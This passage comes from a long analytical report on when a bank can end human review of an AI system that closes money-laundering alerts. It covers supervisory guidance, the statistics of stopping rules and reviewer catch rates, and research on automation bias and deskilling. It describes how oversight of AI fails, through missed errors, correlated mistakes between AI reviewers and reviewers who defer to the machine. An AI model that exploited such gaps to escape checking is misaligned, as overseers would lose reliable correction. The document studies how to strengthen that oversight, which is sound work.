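The agencies did not explain the delay either. Banks may have struggled to build the systems, supervisors may have been hard to satisfy, or both may have been waiting for the new capital rules that regulators finalised in July 2013. The four-quarter minimum was a poor guide to when a bank would finish. The agencies also learned about their own rule from the parallel runs, and later corrected parts of it after reviewing how banks had applied it.

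Banks still had to do the old calculation after leaving the parallel run. The 2013 rules then required them to meet the minimum ratios under both the general rules and the models, and the models' ratios became public.

Some banks never had to go through the procedure. The Federal Reserve's *Advanced Approaches Capital Framework Implementation* (2017) lists three US subsidiaries of foreign banks (HSBC, MUFG and TD) that received approval not to use the advanced approaches. They stayed under the standardised rules. An organisation can also end or avoid an overlap by giving up the new system.

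On 19 March 2026, three US agencies proposed replacing the two calculations that the largest banks now make with a single one. The proposal would eliminate the approaches that rely on banks' internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026) describes the replacement as largely standardised. The agencies took comments until 18 June 2026, according to a summary by the FDIC (2026), which insures US bank deposits.

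If the agencies adopt the proposal, the four-quarter run will disappear because the models it tests will be gone. That would be little evidence of whether four quarters was the right length, but the clearest American example of a fixed parallel period would no longer apply to any bank's capital.

### Principles that leave the length to the bank

For models in general, however, US supervisors set no minimum period for running an old model beside a new one, but asked banks to find out which was better. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued this guidance, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), on 4 April 2011. It covered any quantitative method that turned data into estimates, whether a bank used it to price a bond, approve a loan or measure its own losses.

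The agencies called the main test parallel outcomes analysis. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. In the parallel form, the bank tests the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against realised outcomes (OCC, 2011). If the adjusted model does not outperform the original, the agencies say, it probably needs further changes or even a complete redesign before it replaces the original.

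Suppose a bank adjusts a model that predicts which of its 10,000 borrowers will default in the coming year. The original model forecasts 320 defaults, the adjusted model forecasts 260, and 250 borrowers default. The adjusted model's forecast was much closer to the actual total.

But the bank also uses the model to decide which borrowers to refuse, so it needs the model to rank the riskiest ones highest. Of the 250 borrowers who defaulted, 150 were among the 1,000 that the original model rated riskiest, but only 120 were among the 1,000 that the adjusted model rated riskiest. The adjusted model is therefore worse for choosing customers, even though it is better for estimating the bank's losses. The agencies warned of this problem and recommended a range of tests, since some are better at checking a model's ranking and others at checking its totals.

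This test is stricter than comparing the two systems' outputs, because a new model can't pass by matching an old one that was wrong. The length of the overlap then depends on how quickly the bank learns the actual outcomes. A bank may discover within weeks that a card payment was fraudulent, because the customer complains. For loans it may have to wait a year or more, although it can shorten the wait by testing both models on past loans that it did not use to build them.

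A bank may never learn whether activity it reported was money laundering, because banks often don't hear what became of their reports. The hypothetical bank would have to use its analysts' verdicts instead of confirmed outcomes, and those verdicts can be wrong.

The 2011 guidance describes this test for adjustments to an existing model, so applying it to the replacement of human reviewers is an inference. The inference seems reasonable, because if a bank should show that a small adjustment improves on the original, it should probably have to show at least as much when it replaces the reviewers completely.

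### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 and SR 21-8, the 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The two bank associations got the withdrawal they had asked for within about six months, but not the phase-out periods for legacy systems. The new guidance sets no minimum or maximum parallel period.

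The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Supervisors would therefore not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance by turning off its old monitoring rules early, but the bank would still be accountable for any failure to make legally required reports of suspicious activity.

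The agencies also removed several passages that bear on parallel periods. They still want banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, but the section on outcomes analysis no longer mentions testing the original and adjusted models together. In 2011 they told banks to review each model at least once a year, but now they let each bank decide how often. They also dropped a passage on overrides, cases in which people ignore or reverse a model's output. A bank may still follow the removed passages, and a careful one probably will, but an examiner can no longer cite them.

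Banks can more easily begin using a model before they have finished validating it. The 2011 guidance allowed this when, for example, a bank had too little data for the necessary checks, and it called for other controls to compensate. The 2026 guidance gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a sufficient reason. The bank should then tell the people concerned what the model's limitations are and choose suitable controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Human review of every output would be one such control, although the agencies do not mention it. If a bank relies on human review in this way, it would be natural to reconsider that review once validation is complete.

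The largest gap is in the guidance's scope. The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also exclude fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance still covers other kinds of machine learning.

Under these boundaries, the invented bank's old monitoring rules probably fall outside the guidance, unless somebody used statistics to choose the thresholds. The machine-learning model that replaces them falls inside. The AI system that investigates the resulting alerts and writes a reason for closing each one almost certainly falls outside. The bank would have federal guidance on the system that raises alerts but not on the one that dismisses them, although a wrong dismissal can let a money launderer through just as easily as a missing alert.

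For excluded systems, the agencies say that the bank's own risk management should determine the appropriate controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Until they issue guidance on such systems, a bank that runs human review beside one has to take its principles from texts written for other models.

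### What Britain and Canada ask for

The British and Canadian supervisors also let the bank decide how long a parallel period lasts, but each is more specific than the US agencies about part of the process.

The British text is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. It covers banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. The PRA has since updated it, according to a notice in the online rulebook (*SS1/23*). Under the 2023 version, a bank that materially changes a model should compare its outputs before and after the change with actual outcomes. The PRA calls this parallel outcomes analysis, as the US agencies did in 2011.

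The PRA applies the test to models that recalibrate themselves as new data arrive, including where small changes add up to a material one. Such a model has no obvious cutover date. It may come to differ considerably from the version the bank approved without anyone deciding to replace it. To make the comparison, the bank would need to keep a copy of the earlier version, or at least a record of its outputs.

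*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. OSFI expects an independent review when a bank develops or modifies a model, and tests showing that the model works as intended in production, the live setting where the bank will use it. A test on historical data would probably not be enough, because it would miss faults like the invented bank's late cash deposits.

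In its guideline, OSFI defines a model broadly enough to include AI and tells institutions to prepare for the difficulties of autonomous decision-making, though it does not name generative AI. A Canadian bank would still have trouble arguing that the guideline does not cover an AI system that closes alerts on its own, whereas the US agencies have excluded such systems from theirs.

| Text | Minimum parallel period | Main test of the new model | Who decides when to rely on it |
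|---|---|---|---|
| US capital rule | Four consecutive quarters | Compliance with detailed requirements | The supervisor |
| US guidance, 2011 (replaced) | None | Better forecasts than the original, judged by real outcomes | The bank |
| US guidance, 2026 | None | Validation, generally before first use | The bank |
| UK principles, 2023 version | None | Outputs before and after a change, judged by real outcomes | The bank |
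| Canadian guideline, from 2027 | None | Independent review and tests in live conditions | The bank |

The PRA notes that a bank can use a retired model as a challenger, comparing its output with that of the model in use. OSFI wants institutions to retain a retired model "for a set period as a benchmark or fallback" and to watch for effects on other systems. OSFI leaves the length of that period to the institution, but "set period" implies that somebody should choose an end date.

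That advice is harder to follow when the old control is a team of people. A bank can store a model's code for years at little cost, but to keep analysts as a fallback, it has to keep employing them and give them enough cases to stay in practice. It could instead keep a smaller group to review a sample of cases. That group would provide a benchmark but could not take over all 200 alerts a day at short notice.

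### What a bank would have to show

None of these supervisors has published rules for ending human review of an AI system. Their texts concern quantitative models and describe what supervisors expect, which may differ from what examiners ask during an inspection. Any conclusions about the analyst's desk are therefore inferences, but the texts have enough in common to suggest what a bank should be able to show an examiner.

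The bank would first need a written purpose for the AI system. The US agencies recommend in SR 26-2 that development begin with one, and the PRA wants banks to test a model against its design objectives. At the desk, the purpose might be to close harmless alerts without missing more suspicious cases than the analysts would have missed. The bank could use that purpose to judge whether a disagreement between the analyst and the AI system mattered. If the purpose were only to reduce the time spent on alerts, the system could achieve it while missing more crime. No text calls for a separate statement of what the human review is for, but a bank that means to end the review would be wise to write one.

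An examiner would probably also ask who made the comparison. In 2011, the US agencies said that people without a stake in the result should validate models, and that banks should show this independence through actions and outcomes, not just reporting lines. A record of models that the bank changed because a validator objected would be one sign of it. The 2026 guidance still calls for independence, expertise and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The PRA expects validators to report to different managers from the people who build and own the models.

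Neither the project team nor the analyst is an independent judge of the AI system, because the team wants it to succeed and the analyst may lose her job if it does. When they disagree about an alert, someone with no stake in the answer should decide which was right. The bank should also record who chose the cases and who set the pass mark, because a team that controls those can influence the result even if it judges every alert correctly.

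The bank would then have to explain the differences it found. The 2011 guidance no longer applies, but its advice on this is still useful. The agencies wrote that a difference between a model and a benchmark calls for an investigation but does not prove that the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction. They also warned that agreement, though it counts in a model's favour, can give a bank false comfort.

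The agencies also advised banks to study what happened after people overrode a model. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. By that standard, the two closures a day that the analyst correctly reverses are evidence against relying on the AI system alone. A low number of overrides would not show that the system can be relied on alone, because reviewers may be catching few of its errors. The agencies did not say how a bank should check for that.

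The PRA comes closest to asking for an exit criterion. Its rules cover post-model adjustments, which include overrides and any other changes a bank makes to a model's output because of the model's known weaknesses. The bank should document why each adjustment is necessary and how it will decide when to reduce or remove it. It should also set triggers for revalidating and repairing the model when an adjustment lasts too long. Repeated adjustments for the same weakness may be a sign of a badly designed model.

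An analyst who corrects an AI system's closures does something similar, one case at a time. A bank could apply the PRA's rules to her review almost unchanged, although the PRA did not write them for that purpose. The bank would write down which weakness her review compensates for, what result would allow the bank to reduce the review, and after how many months of continued corrections it must repair the AI system instead of relying on her.

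To end the parallel run, the capital rule also requires a bank to show that it can keep meeting the requirements afterwards, and OSFI wants contingency plans for a model that deteriorates or fails. For the desk, this would mean naming the person who will measure the AI system's errors once the analyst stops reviewing its work, and deciding beforehand what result would restart her review. The supervisors leave the bank to decide how many closures it should check before it ends the review, and how many errors it may find among them.

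## How much evidence is enough to stop reviewing

The analyst at the invented desk correctly reverses two of the AI system's 200 closures a day. While that continues, the bank knows the system gets at least one closure in 100 wrong, and it can see without statistics that the review is useful. If the bank then repairs the system and the reversals stop, it has to decide how long to keep reviewing. One week without reversals is too little evidence to end the review and ten years is far more than enough, so the bank needs a reason to choose a particular point in between.

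### What a clean record proves

Assume for now that the analyst notices every error. Let p be the AI system's error rate, and assume that closures are independent, so an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. The system gets a single closure right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate were 1 in 1,000, the bank would see 1,000 clean closures in a row 37 per cent of the time, so such a run would be weak evidence of a lower error rate. It would see 3,000 in a row only 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians commonly rule out any error rate that would produce a record this clean less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is called the 95 per cent upper bound.

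The bound for any n is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and medical researchers have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They use it to put an upper limit on how common a side effect could be when nobody in a drug trial has had it.

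Suppose the bank will accept one wrong closure in 10,000, or about five a year at this desk. It then needs 30,000 clean closures to bring 3/n down to 1/10,000. At 200 a day, that takes 150 working days, or about seven months.

One error in the record raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the bank then needs about 237 days instead of 150. With two errors it needs 315. A bank that wants 99 per cent confidence instead of 95 needs 230 days even with a clean record. The bound is a worst plausible case, not an estimate of the true error rate. After 30,000 clean closures, the true rate may be close to 1 in 10,000 or a thousand times lower.

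### Errors the reviewer misses

A record can be clean because the system made no errors or because nobody noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was before drawing any conclusion from a trial that found none.

The bank can account for this by including the analyst's catch rate, c, in the calculation. The log records only the errors she catches, which occur at a rate of p times c. A clean record therefore limits pc to 3/n, and p to 3/(cn). If she notices half the errors, the bank needs 60,000 clean closures to get the bound below 1 in 10,000, which takes 300 days instead of 150. If she notices a fifth, it needs 750 days, or about three years. If she approves everything without reading it, no number of clean closures is enough.

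One way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. The equivalent at the desk would be a closure note that leaves out the customer's second account, since an analyst who reads only the note would see no sign of the omission.

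Planted errors give a useful catch rate only if they resemble real ones, and Litvak does not know how closely his do. The measurement is also imprecise. If the analyst finds 50 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 40 to 60 per cent. A cautious bank would use 40 per cent, which extends the run from 300 days to 375.

### Agreement and accuracy

Many comparisons report how often the person and the machine agree, because agreement is easier to count than errors. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, shows how much agreement can differ from accuracy. In its example, 220 people take a new test and an established one, and a more reliable method then shows who has the condition.

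| | People | New test wrong | Established test wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tests agree | 211 | 7 | 7 |
| The two tests disagree | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 220 | 8 | 15 |

The two tests agree on 96 per cent of people, but in seven of the new test's eight errors, the other test made the same mistake. Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. When the FDA quadrupled the number of people without it, agreement rose to 97.5 per cent, although neither test had changed. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at a review desk where nearly every alert is harmless.

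A common response is to send the disagreements to an expert, who decides which side was right. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, describe this as the traditional solution when the established test itself makes mistakes. Adjudication is worth doing. In the FDA's example, it would show that the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, which is good evidence that the new test is better. At the bank, it would also reveal specific faults to fix.

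But adjudicating only the disagreements misses the seven errors the two tests share. A team that assumed both tests were right whenever they agreed would credit the new test with 219 correct results out of 220 (99.5 per cent), when it actually had 212 (96.4 per cent). The FDA points out that even adjudicating by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The agency knows of no valid way to measure accuracy from the disagreements alone.

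Its remedy is to check a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system as well. Suppose the analyst reopens 100 of 30,000 closures, and an independent investigator finds that the AI system was wrong in 40 of them. The investigator then examines 1,000 of the 29,900 closures that the analyst approved and finds two more errors, which suggests about 60 errors in all the approved closures. The bank can then estimate that the system made about 100 errors in 30,000 closures and that the analyst caught 40 per cent of them.

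The estimate is rough because it depends on only two errors. The true number of shared errors could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 215, which puts the catch rate between 16 and 85 per cent. Narrowing that range would take several thousand more investigations. The investigator also has to use better evidence than the analyst had, or she will repeat the analyst's mistakes.

### When checking costs more than it saves

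A fixed ceiling such as 1 in 10,000 doesn't show why the bank chose that number. The bank could instead ask when the review stops being worth its cost. The rule below is simple arithmetic applied to the invented desk, and no supervisor prescribes it.

Let k be the cost of one review and L the average loss from an error that gets through. A review saves the bank money only if the AI system has made an error (probability p) and the analyst notices it (probability c), so the average saving is p × c × L. Reviewing is worth the money as long as p × c × L exceeds k. If L is $20,000, the two errors the analyst caught each day at the original desk would have cost the bank $40,000. If a review takes five minutes and her time costs $48 an hour, k is $4 and a day's reviewing costs $800, so the bank saves 50 times what it spends.

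With a catch rate of one half, the two sides are equal when p = k/(cL) = 4/(0.5 × 20,000), or 1 in 2,500. To end the review with 95 per cent confidence, the bank needs the upper bound on the error rate, 3/(cn), to fall below k/(cL). The catch rate cancels, so the bank needs n = 3L/k = 15,000 clean closures, which takes 75 working days.

| Catch rate | Clean days needed for a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Break-even error rate | Clean days needed to reach break-even |
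|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 1 in 5,000 | 75 |
| 50% | 300 | 1 in 2,500 | 75 |
| 20% | 750 | 1 in 1,000 | 75 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1 in 250 | 75 |

The catch rate cancels because the analyst's review can prevent only the errors she notices, and the log contains only those errors. Review breaks even at one noticed error in every L/k closures, here one in 5,000, which the bank can compare directly with its log. A fixed ceiling covers all the system's errors, so to apply one the bank also has to know what share she misses.

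In the bottom row of the table, an analyst who catches one error in 20 can produce 75 clean days while the AI system makes one error in every 250 closures, or four every five days, at a cost of $16,000 a day. Her review then saves no more than the $800 a day it costs. Passing the break-even test justifies ending that particular review, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. A reviewer who caught half the errors for the same money would save $8,000 a day, so the bank should improve the review before it considers going without one. To know whether the system can run alone, the bank still needs the ceiling.

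The clean run also costs three times L in total, whatever a single review costs. At $4 a review, the bank needs 15,000 clean closures, which cost $60,000 to review. If better software cut the cost to $1, reviewing would be worth continuing for longer, and the bank would need 60,000 clean closures for the same $60,000.

The length of the review therefore depends almost entirely on L, which is very hard to estimate for money laundering. If the bank counts only the fines it expects to pay, L might be $2,000 and the review could end after eight days. If it counts harm to people outside the bank, L might be $200,000 and the review should last three years. The bank should write down its value for L, and whose losses that includes, before the run begins, as it should with any exit criterion.

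Manufacturers have long used similar reasoning. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a break-even rule that the quality-control specialist W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 for choosing between inspecting every item and inspecting none. The rule depends partly on the cost of inspecting one item. Deming wanted factories to improve until they no longer needed to inspect every item. But Papadakis, who supervised quality and inspection systems in manufacturing, reported several cases in which full inspection remained necessary indefinitely, so a break-even rule doesn't guarantee that a review will end.

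### Looking at the results every day

The rule of three assumes that the bank chooses the number of closures beforehand and looks at the result once. In practice, somebody sees the log every day, and the project team wants to stop reviewing as soon as the log contains enough evidence.

Suppose the analyst still notices an average of one error in 5,000 closures, so the review only just pays for itself. If the bank checks the record once, after 75 days, it has a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors and ending the review on false grounds. If it instead restarts the count after each error and ends the review at the first 75 clean days in a row, such a run will eventually occur even if the system never improves. The average wait is about 477 working days, a little under two years.

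Companies that compare two versions of a web page know this problem well. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls repeated testing a "particularly pernicious" way to produce false positives, and *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the chance of a false positive rises to 100 per cent if the monitoring never ends. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing the researchers varied had any effect. An ordinary test applied after every ten respondents produced far too many false findings, while a test designed for repeated looks kept the rate of false findings below 5 per cent.

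During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to stop early without this problem. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), he proposed collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose one of two actions, with the risk of each wrong choice fixed in advance. The bank would first choose two rates of noticed errors, perhaps 1 in 5,000, at which the review is still worth keeping, and 1 in 50,000, at which it clearly isn't.

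The bank then keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each closure, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at the good rate, divided by its probability at the bad rate. A clean closure is slightly more likely at the good rate, so the score is multiplied by about 1.00018. A noticed error is ten times as likely at the bad rate, so the score is divided by 10. The bank ends the review if the score reaches 20 and decides to keep the review if the score falls to 1/20.

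With no errors, the score reaches 20 after about 16,600 closures, or 83 days. The extra eight days beyond the 75 let the bank check the results whenever it likes. One error adds about 64 days. Two errors within the first 44 days push the score below 1/20, and the bank can then stop the test early and repair the system.

A gambler who brings $1 to a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, and the threshold of 20 works for the same reason. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, the score's expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the bank checks it. At worse rates, the chance is lower.

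Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer cases on average if the true rate is one of the two rates being tested. If the true rate lies between them, the score can drift for a long time without reaching either limit, so the bank should also decide what happens if the test has no result by a certain date.

Election officials use Wald's method to decide when people can stop checking a machine's work. In the audits that *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) describes, officials draw ballots at random and compare them with the announced result. They set a risk limit, the greatest chance they will accept of ending the audit when a full hand count would have changed the winner. *RAIRE* (2019) explains that the score starts at 1 and the audit can end once the score exceeds 1 divided by the risk limit. If the score never gets that high, officials count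 every ballot by hand. A bank could likewise keep full review in place when its test is inconclusive.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to a different quantity, the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. This suits an organisation that fixes each fault it finds and is mainly concerned about the ones it hasn't found. In a trial on recorded sessions of AI systems writing software, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions before it could stop, even with a lenient limit of 10 per cent.

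Li and colleagues also tested having an AI judge do most of the checking while people verified only some of its verdicts. This can save experts' time but make the overlap longer. In the version that needed less human checking, people had to check 896 sessions instead of 3,045, but the test ran for 8,943 sessions, almost three times as long. At the desk's 200 cases a day, that would take about 45 days instead of 15.

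### Where the arithmetic fails

These calculations rely on assumptions that often fail in practice. For example, they use a single catch rate for all errors, but people and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose half of the AI system's errors are obvious and the analyst catches 90 per cent of them, while the other half are hard for her too and she catches only 10 per cent. Her overall catch rate is 50 per cent. The errors in the bank's log are mostly obvious ones, and once the bank fixes their causes, the errors that remain are those she rarely catches. If the bank still assumes a catch rate of 50 per cent, it will conclude from 60,000 clean closures that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, when they show only that it is below 1 in 2,000.

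The problem may be worse if the second reviewer is another AI system. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to tell real images from synthetic ones. Pairs of models scored between 0.66 and 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both judges were right and wrong on exactly the same images. People paired with a model scored only 0.26 to 0.34. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models that were individually accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

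Using different models can still catch more errors. Together, the AI reviewers in Litvak's experiment found 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone. But Litvak did not count false alarms, and a group of reviewers that flags almost everything will also find most errors. A bank that replaces its analyst with a second AI system should measure the new catch rate from the beginning.

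Alerts may not be independent either. If they arrive in groups of ten, each about one network of accounts, and the AI system treats every alert in a group the same way, 30,000 closures amount to about 3,000 separate tests. This raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Delayed outcomes have a similar effect to a low catch rate. If the bank learns of a wrong closure only when the police ask about the customer, which usually takes a year, 75 days without a known error are almost no evidence that the closures were right. The bank can limit its count to closures old enough for errors to have been discovered, but then it has to wait that much longer for an answer.

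Some types of case appear rarely or never in the run. If one alert in 200 concerns a charity, 30,000 closures include only 150 of them, and even if the system made no errors on those, its error rate for charities could still be as high as 2 per cent. A run from January to April contains no Christmas trade. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests correcting an unbalanced set of tests by weighting each type of case by its share of real use. Suppose business accounts make up half of the bank's test cases but a tenth of its alerts, and the system is wrong on 2 per cent of business accounts and 0.2 per cent of personal accounts. The overall error rate would be 1.1 per cent in the test but 0.38 per cent in use. Weighting can't correct for a type of case that the bank has never tested.

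An average can also hide rare, very large losses. An average loss of $20,000 per error could mean that nearly every error costs about $5,000 and one in a thousand costs $15 million. These rare errors would account for three-quarters of the total loss. At an error rate of 1 in 2,500, the desk would make a $15 million error about once in 50 years, so 75 days without one, or even several years, would be no reassurance. Li and colleagues accept this as a limit of any method based on sampling. The bank has to handle such errors another way, for example by never letting the AI system close alerts above a certain amount.

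Finally, all of these calculations assume that the system stays the same. If the error rate can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, past cases provide no information about future ones and, as Li and colleagues observe, no stopping rule can work. Their method avoids this problem because, as long as the system and its tasks stay fixed, the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers find more of them. A bank can't rely on that, because criminals change their methods and a supplier may replace the AI model on day 140 of a 150-day run. The bank would then have 140 days of evidence about a system it no longer uses, and would have to start counting again unless it could show that the change hadn't affected the system's judgement.

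## How human reviewers change during a long overlap

The analyst can also change during a long run, even if the supplier never changes the AI system. Experiments on people who do similar work, mostly in medicine and airport security, suggest that a bank can't safely assume the catch rate it measured for her in January still holds in December, after she has spent eleven months confirming correct closures.

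### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one. They missed 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the prevalence effect.

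Other researchers have since found the low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and cancers in mammograms. Training does not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and US airport screeners.

Very rare things are even easier to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. They seem to have adjusted to the frequency of each item separately. At the desk, the AI system might be wrong on one closure in 100 but overlook a customer's second account in only one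 in 2,000. The analyst could be good at catching the system's common mistakes and still miss most of the overlooked second accounts.

One explanation is that people give up sooner. Becker and colleagues describe a quitting threshold, how much someone searches before deciding there is nothing to find, which may drop when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that people can get so used to answering "no" that they answer before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets, attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Any of these could happen to an analyst who clicks "confirm" 198 times out of 200.

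However, she has minutes for each alert instead of seconds, and she compares written reasons with records instead of looking for a shape, so the percentages from these experiments don't apply directly to her. But her targets could become much rarer than any in the laboratory. If the AI system reached the bank's ceiling of one wrong closure in 10,000, an error would reach her about once every 50 working days.

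### People follow a machine that is usually right

The analyst also reads the AI system's answer before she forms her own, which exposes her to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

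| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

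The gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may also have helped the radiologists. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* offers a cleaner comparison, because its nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans showed a harmless feature that the AI system had marked as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63 per cent of the time without AI, but only 23 per cent of the time with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60 to 47 per cent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 per cent.

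That is encouraging for a bank with senior analysts, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the mistakes were false alarms. The bank worries mainly about a false all-clear, which gives the analyst no marked spot to examine and disagree with.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice because the researchers only simulated the AI system. Its suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, far more often than a bank would tolerate, so the experiment could overstate or understate the effect on a bank's analysts. Radiologists who noticed several bad suggestions may have become more careful than an analyst who has seen almost only good ones for months. The analyst also has much more reason to trust the system after a long overlap than the radiologists had after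 their first ten mammograms.

She may also have her own reasons to agree. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University of London, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that an expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. Agreeing can seem less risky. At the bank, an analyst who reopens a harmless alert has wasted time that her manager can count, but nobody may ever discover that she confirmed a wrong closure.

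### Working without the machine

If the bank hid the AI system's answers, the analyst could no longer follow them. But by then she might be worse at judging alerts on her own than when the overlap began.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that started using AI in late 2021 to detect growths in the bowel. The centres then used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

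Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it. The fall was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

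AI may not have caused all, or any, of the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might instead have changed their habits. The biggest falls came at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

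When the doctors did use AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they had it. That difference could be chance, but if AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many trials report, something other than lost skill may have lowered their detection rates both with and without AI.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that such a change is better described as skill reallocation than as simple loss. In their account, doctors practise less at what the machine does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that people need when the machine is absent or wrong. Three of the study's authors replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

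A later trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

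| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
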